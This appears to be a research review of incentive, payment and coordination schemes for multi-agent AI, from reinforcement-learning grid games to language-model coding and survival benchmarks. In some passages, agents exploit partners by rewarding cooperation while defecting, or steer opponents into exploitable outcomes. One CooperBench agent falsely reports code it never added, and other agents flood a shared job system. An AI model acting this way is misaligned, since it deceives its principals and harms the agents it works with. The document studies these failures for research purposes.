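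A harder test, Cleanup, takes place on a small grid with an orchard and a river. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, but apples grow only if an agent clears waste from the river, which earns no reward. In the pairs that Yang and colleagues trained, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected nearly as many apples as a centrally trained pair that shared one reward. Agents with an ordinary "give reward" action also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

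### Gifts without conditions

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) tested a simpler method, in which agents give rewards to one another. Ten agents picked apples in a game called Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if few remain nearby and not at all once an area is bare. An agent could fire one beam to remove others from the game for 25 steps, or another to split a reward of 1 among everyone in range. Lupu and Precup compared agents whose gifts were deducted from their own rewards with agents that had a separate gift budget.

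Agents with a gift budget and agents that couldn't give gifts both overharvested for a long time before they recovered. Agents whose gifts came out of their own reward avoided this and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 training episodes sooner. The gifts seem to have worked partly by accident. Early in training, agents act at random, so they sometimes gave gifts unintentionally and lost reward whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think this taught them to shoot anyone in front of them, and good aim later helped keep the number of harvesters down. Lupu and Precup also found some sign of real restraint. When they switched off both beams, agents from the middle of training harvested more sustainably if their gifts had come out of their own reward. By the end of training, agents had almost stopped giving.

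*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) tested gifts in coordination games. In its stag hunt, two players get 2 each if they hunt together. A player who forages always gets 1, and one who hunts while the other forages takes a loss. Either player could also give the other a gift of 10. The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with everyone hunting.

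| Version of the stag hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 10 for hunting alone | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Loss of 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Loss of 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Loss of 6, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Loss of 6, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Gifts between agents helped when hunting alone carried a large penalty and did slight harm when it didn't. Even in the best case, nearly four in five runs failed to reach the better equilibrium.

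Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that early gifts reduce the risk of hunting. This doesn't quite fit a one-shot game, because an agent chooses its gift and its action at the same moment. The partner receives the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't make hunting any more attractive by comparison. A likelier explanation is that giving lowers the giver's own reward. Learners soon stop giving and fall back on whichever action they already favoured, so those that leaned towards hunting have a better chance of sticking with it.

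Wang and colleagues also proved that an agent never gains by giving money away in a one-off game, because it always does better by making the same move and keeping the money. This reasoning doesn't apply to a promise to pay a partner for hunting stag, because the partner can earn the payment only by hunting stag.

### Thanks, refusals and changing rewards

*Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme in which agents respond to the rewards they receive from one another. After each step, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected thanks its neighbours with a token worth 1. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward. If it is then doing at least as well as it expected, it sends a token back. Otherwise, it sends back a penalty of the same size. An agent that profits at a neighbour's expense will therefore send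 that neighbour a token and receive a penalty in return.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, two cooperators each gain two tokens and end up with 1. A lone defector drops from 0 to −1, the victim rises from −3 to −2, and two defectors still get −2. A player whose partner cooperates now does better to cooperate, and a player whose partner defects does equally well either way. Unlike a promise between hunters, these tokens are extra rewards that the developers allow agents to hand out, and they don't come out of any agent's own payoff.

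Phan and colleagues tested the method on the prisoner's dilemma, Harvest and Coin. In Coin, an agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. Over 20 runs with two and with four agents, the token scheme produced higher total rewards than gifts or learned incentive functions, and agents left more of one another's coins alone. In Harvest, it also kept the harvest steady among twelve agents. But when agents judged how well they were doing only by past rewards, ignoring expected future rewards, they ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

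A token of fixed value also has to suit the size of the game's payoffs. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is ten times larger, two cooperators end up with −8 each, while a lone defector gets −1, so defecting is again the better choice. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, likewise criticise the need to tune the token by hand.

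*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the token with the difference between two agents' rewards. An agent that is doing well sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own recent average reward and sends back the result, which one agent adds to its reward and the other subtracts. If one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, the two swap payoffs, so the defector gets −3 and the cooperator gets 0. They still swap if every payoff is multiplied by ten.

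Altmann and colleagues tested this with rewards that grew steadily, shrank, jumped, or swung up and down. Cooperation dipped only when the swinging rewards were close to zero, and then recovered. The fixed token usually lost much of its effect and sometimes did worse than no incentives.

These tests all used social dilemmas, but the swap would also suit the stag hunt. A lone stag hunter would get 3 and the partner who left would get nothing, as if each had promised the other 3. By the formula above, the threshold would fall to zero.

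### Rewards from a designer, and influence without payment

If one organisation trains all the agents, it can set their rewards. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Peysakhovich and Lerer that rewards each agent with the sum of all agents' payoffs. In the stag hunt, hunters who care only about the total catch have a threshold of 3/8, the same as self-interested hunters who promise each other rewards of 1.5. Larger promises lower the threshold further, so promised rewards between self-interested agents can work better than a shared goal.

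An outsider who can't change what the agents want can still promise them money, and sometimes never has to pay it. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes work by Monderer and Tennenholtz in which an outside party promises payments only for outcomes that won't happen once the promise is made. For example, a landowner could offer 4 to any hunter who hunts stag while his partner doesn't. Hunting stag then pays 4 whatever the partner does, so both hunters do it and the landowner owes nothing.

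The same method works on the unmarked road. If an outsider offers 2 to any driver who keeps right while the other keeps left, both will keep right. Because only one party makes the offer, two promises can't cancel each other out. But the outsider must know the payoffs, and the agents must believe the offer.

A firm that runs all its own agents will therefore usually find it simpler to set the rewards or rules itself. Peer rewards make more sense when agents have different owners or can see one another's work better than any designer can.

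In *opponent shaping*, which needs no payments, an agent chooses its actions partly to influence what the other agent learns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it might cooperate only after its partner has cooperated, so that the partner learns that defecting lowers its own long-term reward. The best-known method, LOLA, which Foerster and others published in 2018, estimates how the agent's behaviour will affect the opponent's next learning step.

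Yang and colleagues' agents did about as well as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Escape Room, LOLA agents with an added "give reward" action succeeded only some of the time. One reason may be that LOLA agents use the same actions to play the game and to teach, whereas an agent with a separate incentive function can teach without changing how it plays. Opponent-shaping methods such as LOLA, however, don't need a system for transferring rewards.

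### Who pays for enforcement

An agent that rewards good behaviour gives up some of its own payoff while everyone benefits, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that this can make cooperation rise and collapse in cycles. In their model, ten agents can each pay 1 to add 3 to a common fund. Some contributors also pay 0.35 to impose a fine of 2 on a defector, an agent that doesn't contribute. As long as there are defectors to fine, contributors who leave the fining to others earn more than those who do it. Agents therefore learn to stop fining, and then defection takes over.

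Dong and colleagues' solution is to push agents that behave alike to reward and penalise in the same way. In their model, contributors tend to do what most other contributors do, whether that is fining or not fining. Cooperation can then last if enough agents fine at the start. The same idea stabilised cooperation in more complex games. But somebody has to build this tendency into the agents, and a developer that wants its agent to profit from other agents' efforts has no reason to do so.

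Enforcement is a smaller problem in the stag hunt, where a successful promise costs nothing, than in the Escape Room, where the agent at the door has to pay as long as its partner needs persuading. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) offers some reassurance for cases like the Escape Room. In its model, people whose learning agents play on their behalf often have a selfish reason to let those agents pay one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, both people end up better off.

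### Bribery and extortion

An agent that can reward others can also use rewards to exploit them. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, their agent rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself. The combined payoff was close to −3, better than the −4 from mutual defection but worse than the −2 from mutual cooperation.

Phan and colleagues warn that if tokens are worth much more than the penalties in a game, an agent may learn to bribe the other agents. Their scheme limits this by counting at most one token of thanks and one reply per step, however many neighbours an agent has.

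A promise can also serve as a threat. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when only driver 1 swerves. Suppose driver 1 promises to pay 20 to driver 2 only if that happens. Swerving could then leave driver 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash, so driver 1 will certainly go straight. Driver 2 has to swerve, so driver 1 gets 2 without paying anything and the total falls to 2.

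Jackson and Wilkie proved in 2005 that when players can all make unlimited promises at the same time, some games lose the good equilibrium they had without promises. According to *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), Ellingsen and Paltseva replied that an efficient equilibrium always exists if players can propose fuller contracts, with punishments as well as rewards.

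Geffner and colleagues limit the size of promises. Players make them in rounds, with a cap on each round, and any player can end the process. In their example, two players currently get 0 each, and a joint project would bring player 1 a gain of 10 and player 2 a loss of 3. Player 1 promises 1 in each of six rounds, so player 1 ends up with 4 and player 2 with 3. If either player deviates, both stop and return to the original equilibrium, and the cap ensures that no single promise is large enough to disrupt that equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, players can use this method to reach any outcome that has the highest possible total payoff and leaves everyone better off than at the start.

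The proof shows that such an equilibrium exists, but the players still have to find it. They may also disagree about how to divide the gain, which is a new coordination problem. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split.

### Payments for the wrong thing

Peer rewards can help with credit assignment only if agents reward the right behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested this in Cleanup by pairing a trained apple-picker with scripted partners. For much of training, the apple-picker rewarded shots that cleared waste more than shots that missed. Later it began rewarding misses too, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it had "forgotten" the difference.

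In the Escape Room, rewards stayed accurate as long as agents experimented enough for the agents giving them to keep seeing mistakes. But experimenting agents sometimes abandon behaviour that works.

Lupu and Precup's gifts were much cruder. The agents all looked alike and each gift went to everyone in range, so an agent couldn't reward a helpful neighbour and leave out a cheat. Altmann and colleagues reduce another source of error by averaging a neighbour's reward over many steps, so that one unlucky result doesn't look like exploitation.

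### Payments the recipient has to accept

In all these experiments, an incentive is a number added to the recipient's reward during training. Yang and colleagues note that their agents cannot refuse these incentives, but an agent from another developer could ignore them. Hammond and colleagues doubt that methods requiring every agent to use the same learning algorithm will help when independent, self-interested companies build the agents.

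The schemes can work despite some non-compliance. Phan and colleagues had one agent ignore all or part of the token exchange. With four agents playing Coin, total reward fell but stayed above that of ordinary learners. With twelve agents playing Harvest, it did not fall. Even when each attempt to send or receive a message had an 80% chance of failing, agents in Coin still took their own colour at least half the time.

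False reports may do more damage than missing ones. In Altmann and colleagues' scheme, the size of a penalty depends on the reward that a neighbour reports, so a neighbour can penalise an innocent agent by reporting a false figure. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest random audits as one possible remedy.

Paying agents real money would avoid some of these difficulties. An agent whose principal cares about its budget has a reason to accept a payment regardless of how its developer trained it, and a bank transfer is easier to check than a reported reward. But the agent would have to recognise the offer and work out its value.

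### From small grids to language models

The simulations are small. Altmann and colleagues' tests, among the most recent, used at most twelve agents, in matrix games and on simple grids. Few of the experiments address miscoordination directly, and those that do leave out the important case of agents that have not trained together. In Wang and colleagues' game with two equally good solutions, the agents coordinated in every run, with or without gifts, but they had trained together. Hu and colleagues' lever game shows that agents that coordinate well with their training partners can still fail to coordinate with strangers.

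In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues pointed out that peer incentivisation had not really been applied to language-model agents. The same was true of opponent shaping. Later that year, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed that language-model agents can influence what their partners learn through interaction alone. This ability can serve cooperation or exploitation. The agents improved coordination in a repeated stag hunt, but they also steered opponents towards outcomes they could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

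Payments might influence language-model agents more quickly, because these agents can respond to a promise as soon as they read it, without first learning its value over thousands of episodes. Whether they respond sensibly depends partly on how they behave with unfamiliar partners.

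## Experiments with language-model agents that have made no prior agreement

Researchers test how well an agent works with unfamiliar partners by comparing two scores. The agent earns its self-play score with a copy of itself and its cross-play score with independently made partners. An agent that can't do the task scores badly on both. If it scores well in self-play and badly in cross-play, it can do the task but probably doesn't share a convention with its new partners.

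*ConventionPlay* (2026) scores every possible pair of agents in a grid to find out which are compatible. Suppose four programs use a lamp to signal whether a cat or a dog is present, and a pair scores 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one. Two programs light the lamp for a cat and two for a dog. Each program scores 10 when paired with itself but averages −3.3 with the other three, because only one of them uses the same code. The four programs are equally good, so the whole gap of 13.3 points comes from the difference in codes.

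In an early cross-play test of language models by Hammond and colleagues, two models tuned to different countries' driving rules had to clear a path for an ambulance approaching from behind on a two-lane road. Each model picked a simple move, such as changing lane or keeping its speed, and the pair usually failed to clear a path. A pair tuned to the same country's rules would have made a cleaner comparison, because the tuning alone might have made the models worse at driving. But the tuned models often chose different sides to pull over to, so the clashing rules probably explain most of the failures. Hammond and colleagues caution that their experiment left out the complex sensors and continuous control involved in real driving.

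In that experiment, the researchers supplied the conflicting conventions. Later work asks whether language models come up with conflicting conventions by themselves.

### Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues studied this with a set of small games. They told the agents that they would play with independently made partners and should try to do well with them. In the game they analysed most closely, Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a wall. Both receive the same score. Alice can do one of four things:

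- end the game for 1 point;
- remove the wall, which costs 5 points and lets Bob see the animal;
- turn on a lamp on Bob's side, for free;
- leave the lamp off, also for free.

If the game continues, Bob can stop for 0.5 points or guess the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

Removing the wall guarantees −5 + 10 = 5. A pair with an agreed code for the lamp would get 10 every time. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so strangers who rely on the lamp will match half the time and average 0. If *p* is the probability that Bob reads the lamp as Alice intends, signalling beats removing the wall only when

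10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 5,

that is, when *p* is above 3/4. This is the same confidence that a hunter needed in the original stag hunt.

Hayler and colleagues asked several models for Alice's move 100 times each. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall, and GPT-5.2 did so about 75% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the lamp regardless of which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information. Gemini 3 Pro always lit the lamp for a cat, which worked well with another copy of Gemini but badly with other models. In one game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better, but it still chose "on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described "on means dog" as the natural convention and guessed wrong.

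Hayler and colleagues got worse results when they added a sentence to the instructions telling the models that their partner was a copy. Knowing this might be expected to help, since whatever seems natural to one copy should seem natural to the other. With the added sentence, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the lamp on regardless of the animal.

### Failures in nine games

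The other games test different kinds of coordination. The table shows how often two copies of the same model failed when each copy chose its moves one at a time. In the columns marked "with advice", both copies had read a short text about coordination, discussed below.

| Game | What the pair has to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | With advice | GPT-5.2 | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Identify an animal only one player sees | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
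| Ad-hoc conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game, building a code along the way | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| The same with scrambled signals | Build a code without knowing which signal each button sends | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card when one code is best | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | Signal a card when two codes are equally good | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
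| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other where only one fits | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Matrix game | Pick a row and a column that meet at a reward | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Permuted levers | Match levers over ten rounds, with the numbers shuffled | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that both models had high failure rates in seven of the nine games, all except the tunnel and the levers. They expected almost no failures in games this simple, so they count some low rates as high. But each model was playing with copies of itself, and even these copies often failed to coordinate.

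Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs to play both roles. In Cat and Dog, the programs averaged 9.75 when one program played both Alice and Bob. When programs by different models played together, they averaged −0.51, close to the 0 expected of strangers who guess. In the ten-round game of ad-hoc conventions, the same change in pairing lowered the average from 96 to 25.

Separate runs of one model could also be incompatible. In Cat and Dog, Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged −7.5 together, though across only three pairs. Gemini 3 Pro's programs all used the same code and scored 10.

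### Wording and language

Changing the words in a game's description changed how models played, even though the moves and payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Translating the description into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game for 1 point.

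The programs show how words led to incompatible codes. Many put the animals in alphabetical order and matched the first animal to the first signal. Some treated "on" as the first signal, while others started with "off", by analogy with 0 and 1 in computer code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In English, cat comes before dog, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

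The names of cards and actions can also help agents coordinate. In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, a cautious pair can get 8 points without using a signalling code. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched the cards to the actions in alphabetical order. A method such as other-play, which ignores names, would have scored 8. In another game, where one player hints at a card by showing a similar one, models that chose their own moves instead of writing programs did as well as people.

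Agents can fail to coordinate when the wording of a problem suggests one choice and the payoffs suggest another, even though either cue would work if every agent followed it. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a set of levers in which one had a slightly higher payoff, 1.01, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

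### Capability and reasoning effort

Results are mixed on whether stronger models notice that they have no agreed code. A model's *reasoning effort* setting controls roughly how much it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Raising this from low to high reduced GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog from 3.23 to 0.86. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, smaller models more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist.

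Newer and larger models improved with effort, but by very different amounts. The table shows how often each one removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is generally much more capable than GPT-5.2, yet it removed the wall far less often.

These percentages measure caution, which is only useful if the partner might use a different code. If every model came to read a lit lamp as "cat", removing the wall would waste 5 points. The models in these experiments were far from that level of agreement.

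### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues propose a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text of general principles that every developer gives to its agents. It describes how to choose an action in any game, without specifying what the lamp means. Their hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or on a division of roles that the players could just as well swap.

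The text worked very well in Cat and Dog. Hayler and colleagues paired four models in every combination, with five games for each. The pairs' average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the text, but every pair scored exactly 5 with it. Showing the models examples of good coordination in three other games was much less reliable, and the averages again ranged from −1 to 7.

In the ten-round game of ad-hoc conventions, however, the same caution lowered scores. Before reading the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83, because the players could build a code as they went along. After reading it, both models took the safe option in every round and scored 50. Their failure rate fell to zero, but they no longer benefited from learning about their partner.

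On the brittle bridge, Grok's failure rate doubled because each copy waited for the other to go first. Its average score still rose from −150 to −16, since a collapse loses 1,000 points and waiting loses only 1 per turn. A firm would probably accept more failures of this kind to avoid a serious accident, and Hayler and colleagues also prefer too little coordination to a reckless guess.

The text helped programs less. In Cat and Dog, it raised the average score between different models from −0.51 to 4.46, but in most other games it did not close the gap between self-play and cross-play. In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, where the programs already used the same signaling code, the text lowered the average from 9.53 to 7.10.

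Because a hand-written text suits some games better than others, Hayler and colleagues also searched for one automatically:

1. A language model writes five candidate texts.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast writes programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge without seeing any of the texts. A second model, acting as a critic, revises the programs to comply with the text being tested.
3. The revised programs play one another, and their average cross-play score becomes the text's score for that game.
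4. GPT-5.4 takes one of the best texts and changes it, for example by adding, removing or rewording a point.
5. The new text stays in the running unless another text does at least as well in both games and better in one.

After 20 rounds of changes, the search produced a single sentence about a third as long as the hand-written text, beginning "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". Although the search had used only programs, the sentence also helped Grok more than the hand-written text did when Grok chose its own moves. The sentence brought modest gains when programs by different models played together, but none when the programs came from separate runs of one model. Neither text improved scores in a reduced version of the card game Hanabi.

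### Whether developers would adopt the same text

Hayler and colleagues assume that independent developers can agree on a text, which is easier than agreeing on a code for every situation. They compare the text to the "constitutions" that set general safety principles for some models. But a developer also has to want its agents to follow the text.

Gemini 3 Pro's programs show why it might not. In Cat and Dog, they scored 10 with one another and −1.63 with other models' programs. When all the models had the text, the scores were 5 and 4.72. If a share *s* of the partners come from other developers, the text is worthwhile for Gemini's developer when

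5(1 − *s*) + 4.72*s* > 10(1 − *s*) − 1.63*s*,

which means when *s* is above about 44%. A developer whose agents mostly work with their own copies would do better without the text, unless the agents could tell who their partner was and follow it only with strangers.

In Cat and Dog, at least, a developer can benefit from making its agent cautious even if other developers do not. A cautious agent playing Alice removes the wall and gets 5 with any competent partner. As Bob, it does not try to interpret a stranger's lamp and gets 0.5. If it plays both roles equally often, it averages 2.75 with partners who always signal, instead of 0.

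The bridge is different because one agent has to go first. Two agents that both follow a rule to avoid arbitrary roles can wait forever, so the text would need a way to break ties. Treutlein and colleagues' objection to agreeing on arbitrary tie-breaks in advance would then apply again.

### From small games to working systems

Small games make it easy to see why a pair of agents failed. In a large software project, a bad result could come from poor planning, a misunderstood request or a programming error. In Cat and Dog, researchers can see that one player meant "cat" and the other understood "dog". Hayler and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in reduced Hanabi, where one player assumed that every hinted card was safe to play, but the other hadn't meant the hints that way.

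The researchers regard success in such games as necessary but not sufficient for good coordination in practice. It may not even be necessary, since an agent that signals recklessly in Cat and Dog might do well in an office where it could ask what a signal meant. The failure rates also depend on which games the researchers chose, so they don't show how often working systems would fail. Narrow Tunnel was modelled on an incident in which two driverless cars each kept giving way to the other, yet Grok and GPT-5.2 almost never failed at it when choosing their own moves, while programs written by different models failed in 17% of runs.

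Newer agents have done much better in larger games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to two hours to write a program, test it in self-play and revise it. One set of tests used Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes, often with different information about the order. The table gives averages over six kitchens. Cross-play here means pairing programs from separate runs of the same method.

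| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain this, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and its programs also coordinated well in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves.

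More capable models did better, but capability was only part of the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol, which rarely removed the wall in Cat and Dog, did well here when it had time to test and revise a program. Chirra and colleagues found that revising was important for consistently good cross-play. They also told the model in every run to avoid private conventions that work only with a copy of itself. This instruction is close to a coordination-friendly definition, so the agents had a little more in common than strangers would. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A developer who tests agents only with their own copies could therefore make the problem worse by switching to a more capable model.

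Agents can also follow a detailed agreement written in ordinary language. Chirra and colleagues gave some agents a guide to the hints that human Hanabi players use, then paired the agents' programs with a bot built to follow that guide. With the guide, Claude Fable 5.1's average score rose from 14.9 to 20.3 out of 25, close to the 21.1 the bot scored when paired with itself. The best earlier method they tested scored 5.6.

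All of these partners were programs. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that tests with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use programs that imitate human play. Chirra and colleagues also used such programs, but warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

### A larger world

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, June 2026) reports less encouraging results from a much broader test. Teams of three agents play a survival game called Alem, where they explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks require agents to act at the same moment, and others require one agent to finish what another has started. The game generates new combinations of these tasks each time, so a team can't memorise them.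 Agents can send messages, but they start without an agreed plan.

The researchers tested 13 language models, each in a team with two copies of itself, and compared them with teams trained by reinforcement learning for a billion steps. The scores are percentages of the maximum possible reward.

| Team | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
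| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model | 18.1% | 18.6% | 15.4% |
| Best reinforcement learners | 21.4% | 19.9% | 15.3% |

The maximum score is very hard to reach. Three of the researchers played one session at each of the easy and hard levels, and scored 26.6% on the easy level and 22.1% on the hard one. The comparison with reinforcement learning also puts the language models at a disadvantage, because the trained teams had practised in this world and the language models had only a written description of the rules. Gemini still matched the trained teams on the hard level.

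The harder levels require closer timing and more specialised roles, but the language models' average hardly changed. Tessera and colleagues think most models coordinated too poorly at every level for the extra difficulty to matter much.

Poor general ability doesn't explain all of this. On the hard level, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% for tasks that require coordination. Gemini earned 17.5% of the coordination reward, but only 5.3% when the researchers blocked its messages. The study covers one game, and its models are older than the ones that did best in Overcooked.

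Tessera and colleagues also ran a test close to cross-play, using six teams that each combined different models. They compared each team with the average result of its three models when each worked with copies of itself. All six mixed teams earned less of the coordination reward, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five of them did better at ordinary tasks. Results also varied with the roles assigned to the models. A team of Gemini and two smaller Gemma models earned 5.0% of the coordination reward with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner, compared with 11.9% for the same models working with their own copies.

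## Experiments with teams of language-model agents that can talk

When Tessera and colleagues blocked messages in their survival game, teams of Gemini agents lost more than two-thirds of their reward for coordination. So talking can help a great deal, and the theory of cheap talk suggests it should help most among agents that share a goal and have no reason to lie.

In an experiment by Anthropic, agents that could not talk to each other coordinated badly. They had to get jobs through a system that could accept only a limited number, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second, which flooded the system. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Anthropic suggests giving such agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions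 and the model.

### Agreeing where to work and what to build

The most direct way to test whether communication helps agents is to remove it and see whether the same agents do worse. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on real open-source projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. A pair succeeded only if the researchers could merge the two copies and the merged program passed the tests for both features.

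Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. Removing the message channel made no statistically significant difference to success, even though agents with the channel spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. Messaging did reduce merge conflicts, in which two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways, for four of the five models tested.

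Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. The agents were fairly good at agreeing who would change which lines. But one pair divided the lines without overlap and still failed, because the agents never discussed what values their code should use. Similarly, two buying agents could agree to order on different days and still buy twice as many bearings as the firm needs.

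The researchers also examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for instance by reporting that it had added code that was missing from the final version. The remaining 26% were failures to exchange information, such as unanswered questions. Models of cheap talk mostly leave out the first two problems. In these models, a player who believes an announcement acts on it, and a player with no reason to abandon a plan carries it out.

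Pairs that started with a plan had merge conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for pairs that didn't. The pattern held at seven of eight levels of difficulty, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because agents find easy tasks easier to plan.

These models are now old, and Anthropic found large differences between model generations in a bigger experiment. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic measured how many of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the shared version, and how much the agents worked on the same files.

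| Claude models | Proposed changes merged | Work on the same files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, and a much smaller share in larger teams | Common, but the changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Rare, because agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively common |

In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they abandoned many that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, shared files and still merged most of its work. All the games the agents built were bad, so a high merge rate shows only that they could combine their work.

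Communication seems to help most on work that agents could also do separately. Anthropic had 45 agents with a forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, using 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use). Agents that independently searched assigned places found 21, using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the code that the independent agents had to search, and without those the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the team found mostly different ones, partly by specialising and building its own tools. An agent that missed a flaw in this search did no damage to anyone else's work, whereas in the game one agent's mistake could break another's code.

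### Facts that stay with one agent

Talking doesn't help agents if none of them mentions the decisive fact. The standard test of this is the *hidden profile*, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to work by the psychologists Stasser and Titus in 1985. Suppose four agents have to choose between two suppliers. All of them know the same two facts in favour of supplier A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of supplier B. Each agent therefore leans towards A, but together they know two facts for A and four for B.

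*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses a version of the task for language models in which agents aren't told whether the others have the same facts. It also tests a single agent that has all the facts. That agent's score is the most a group could be expected to achieve, so a lower group score points to a problem with the group's discussion rather than its members' reasoning.

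Anthropic ran 400 such discussions for each of several models, with groups of four agents choosing between two job candidates, investments or properties. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%.

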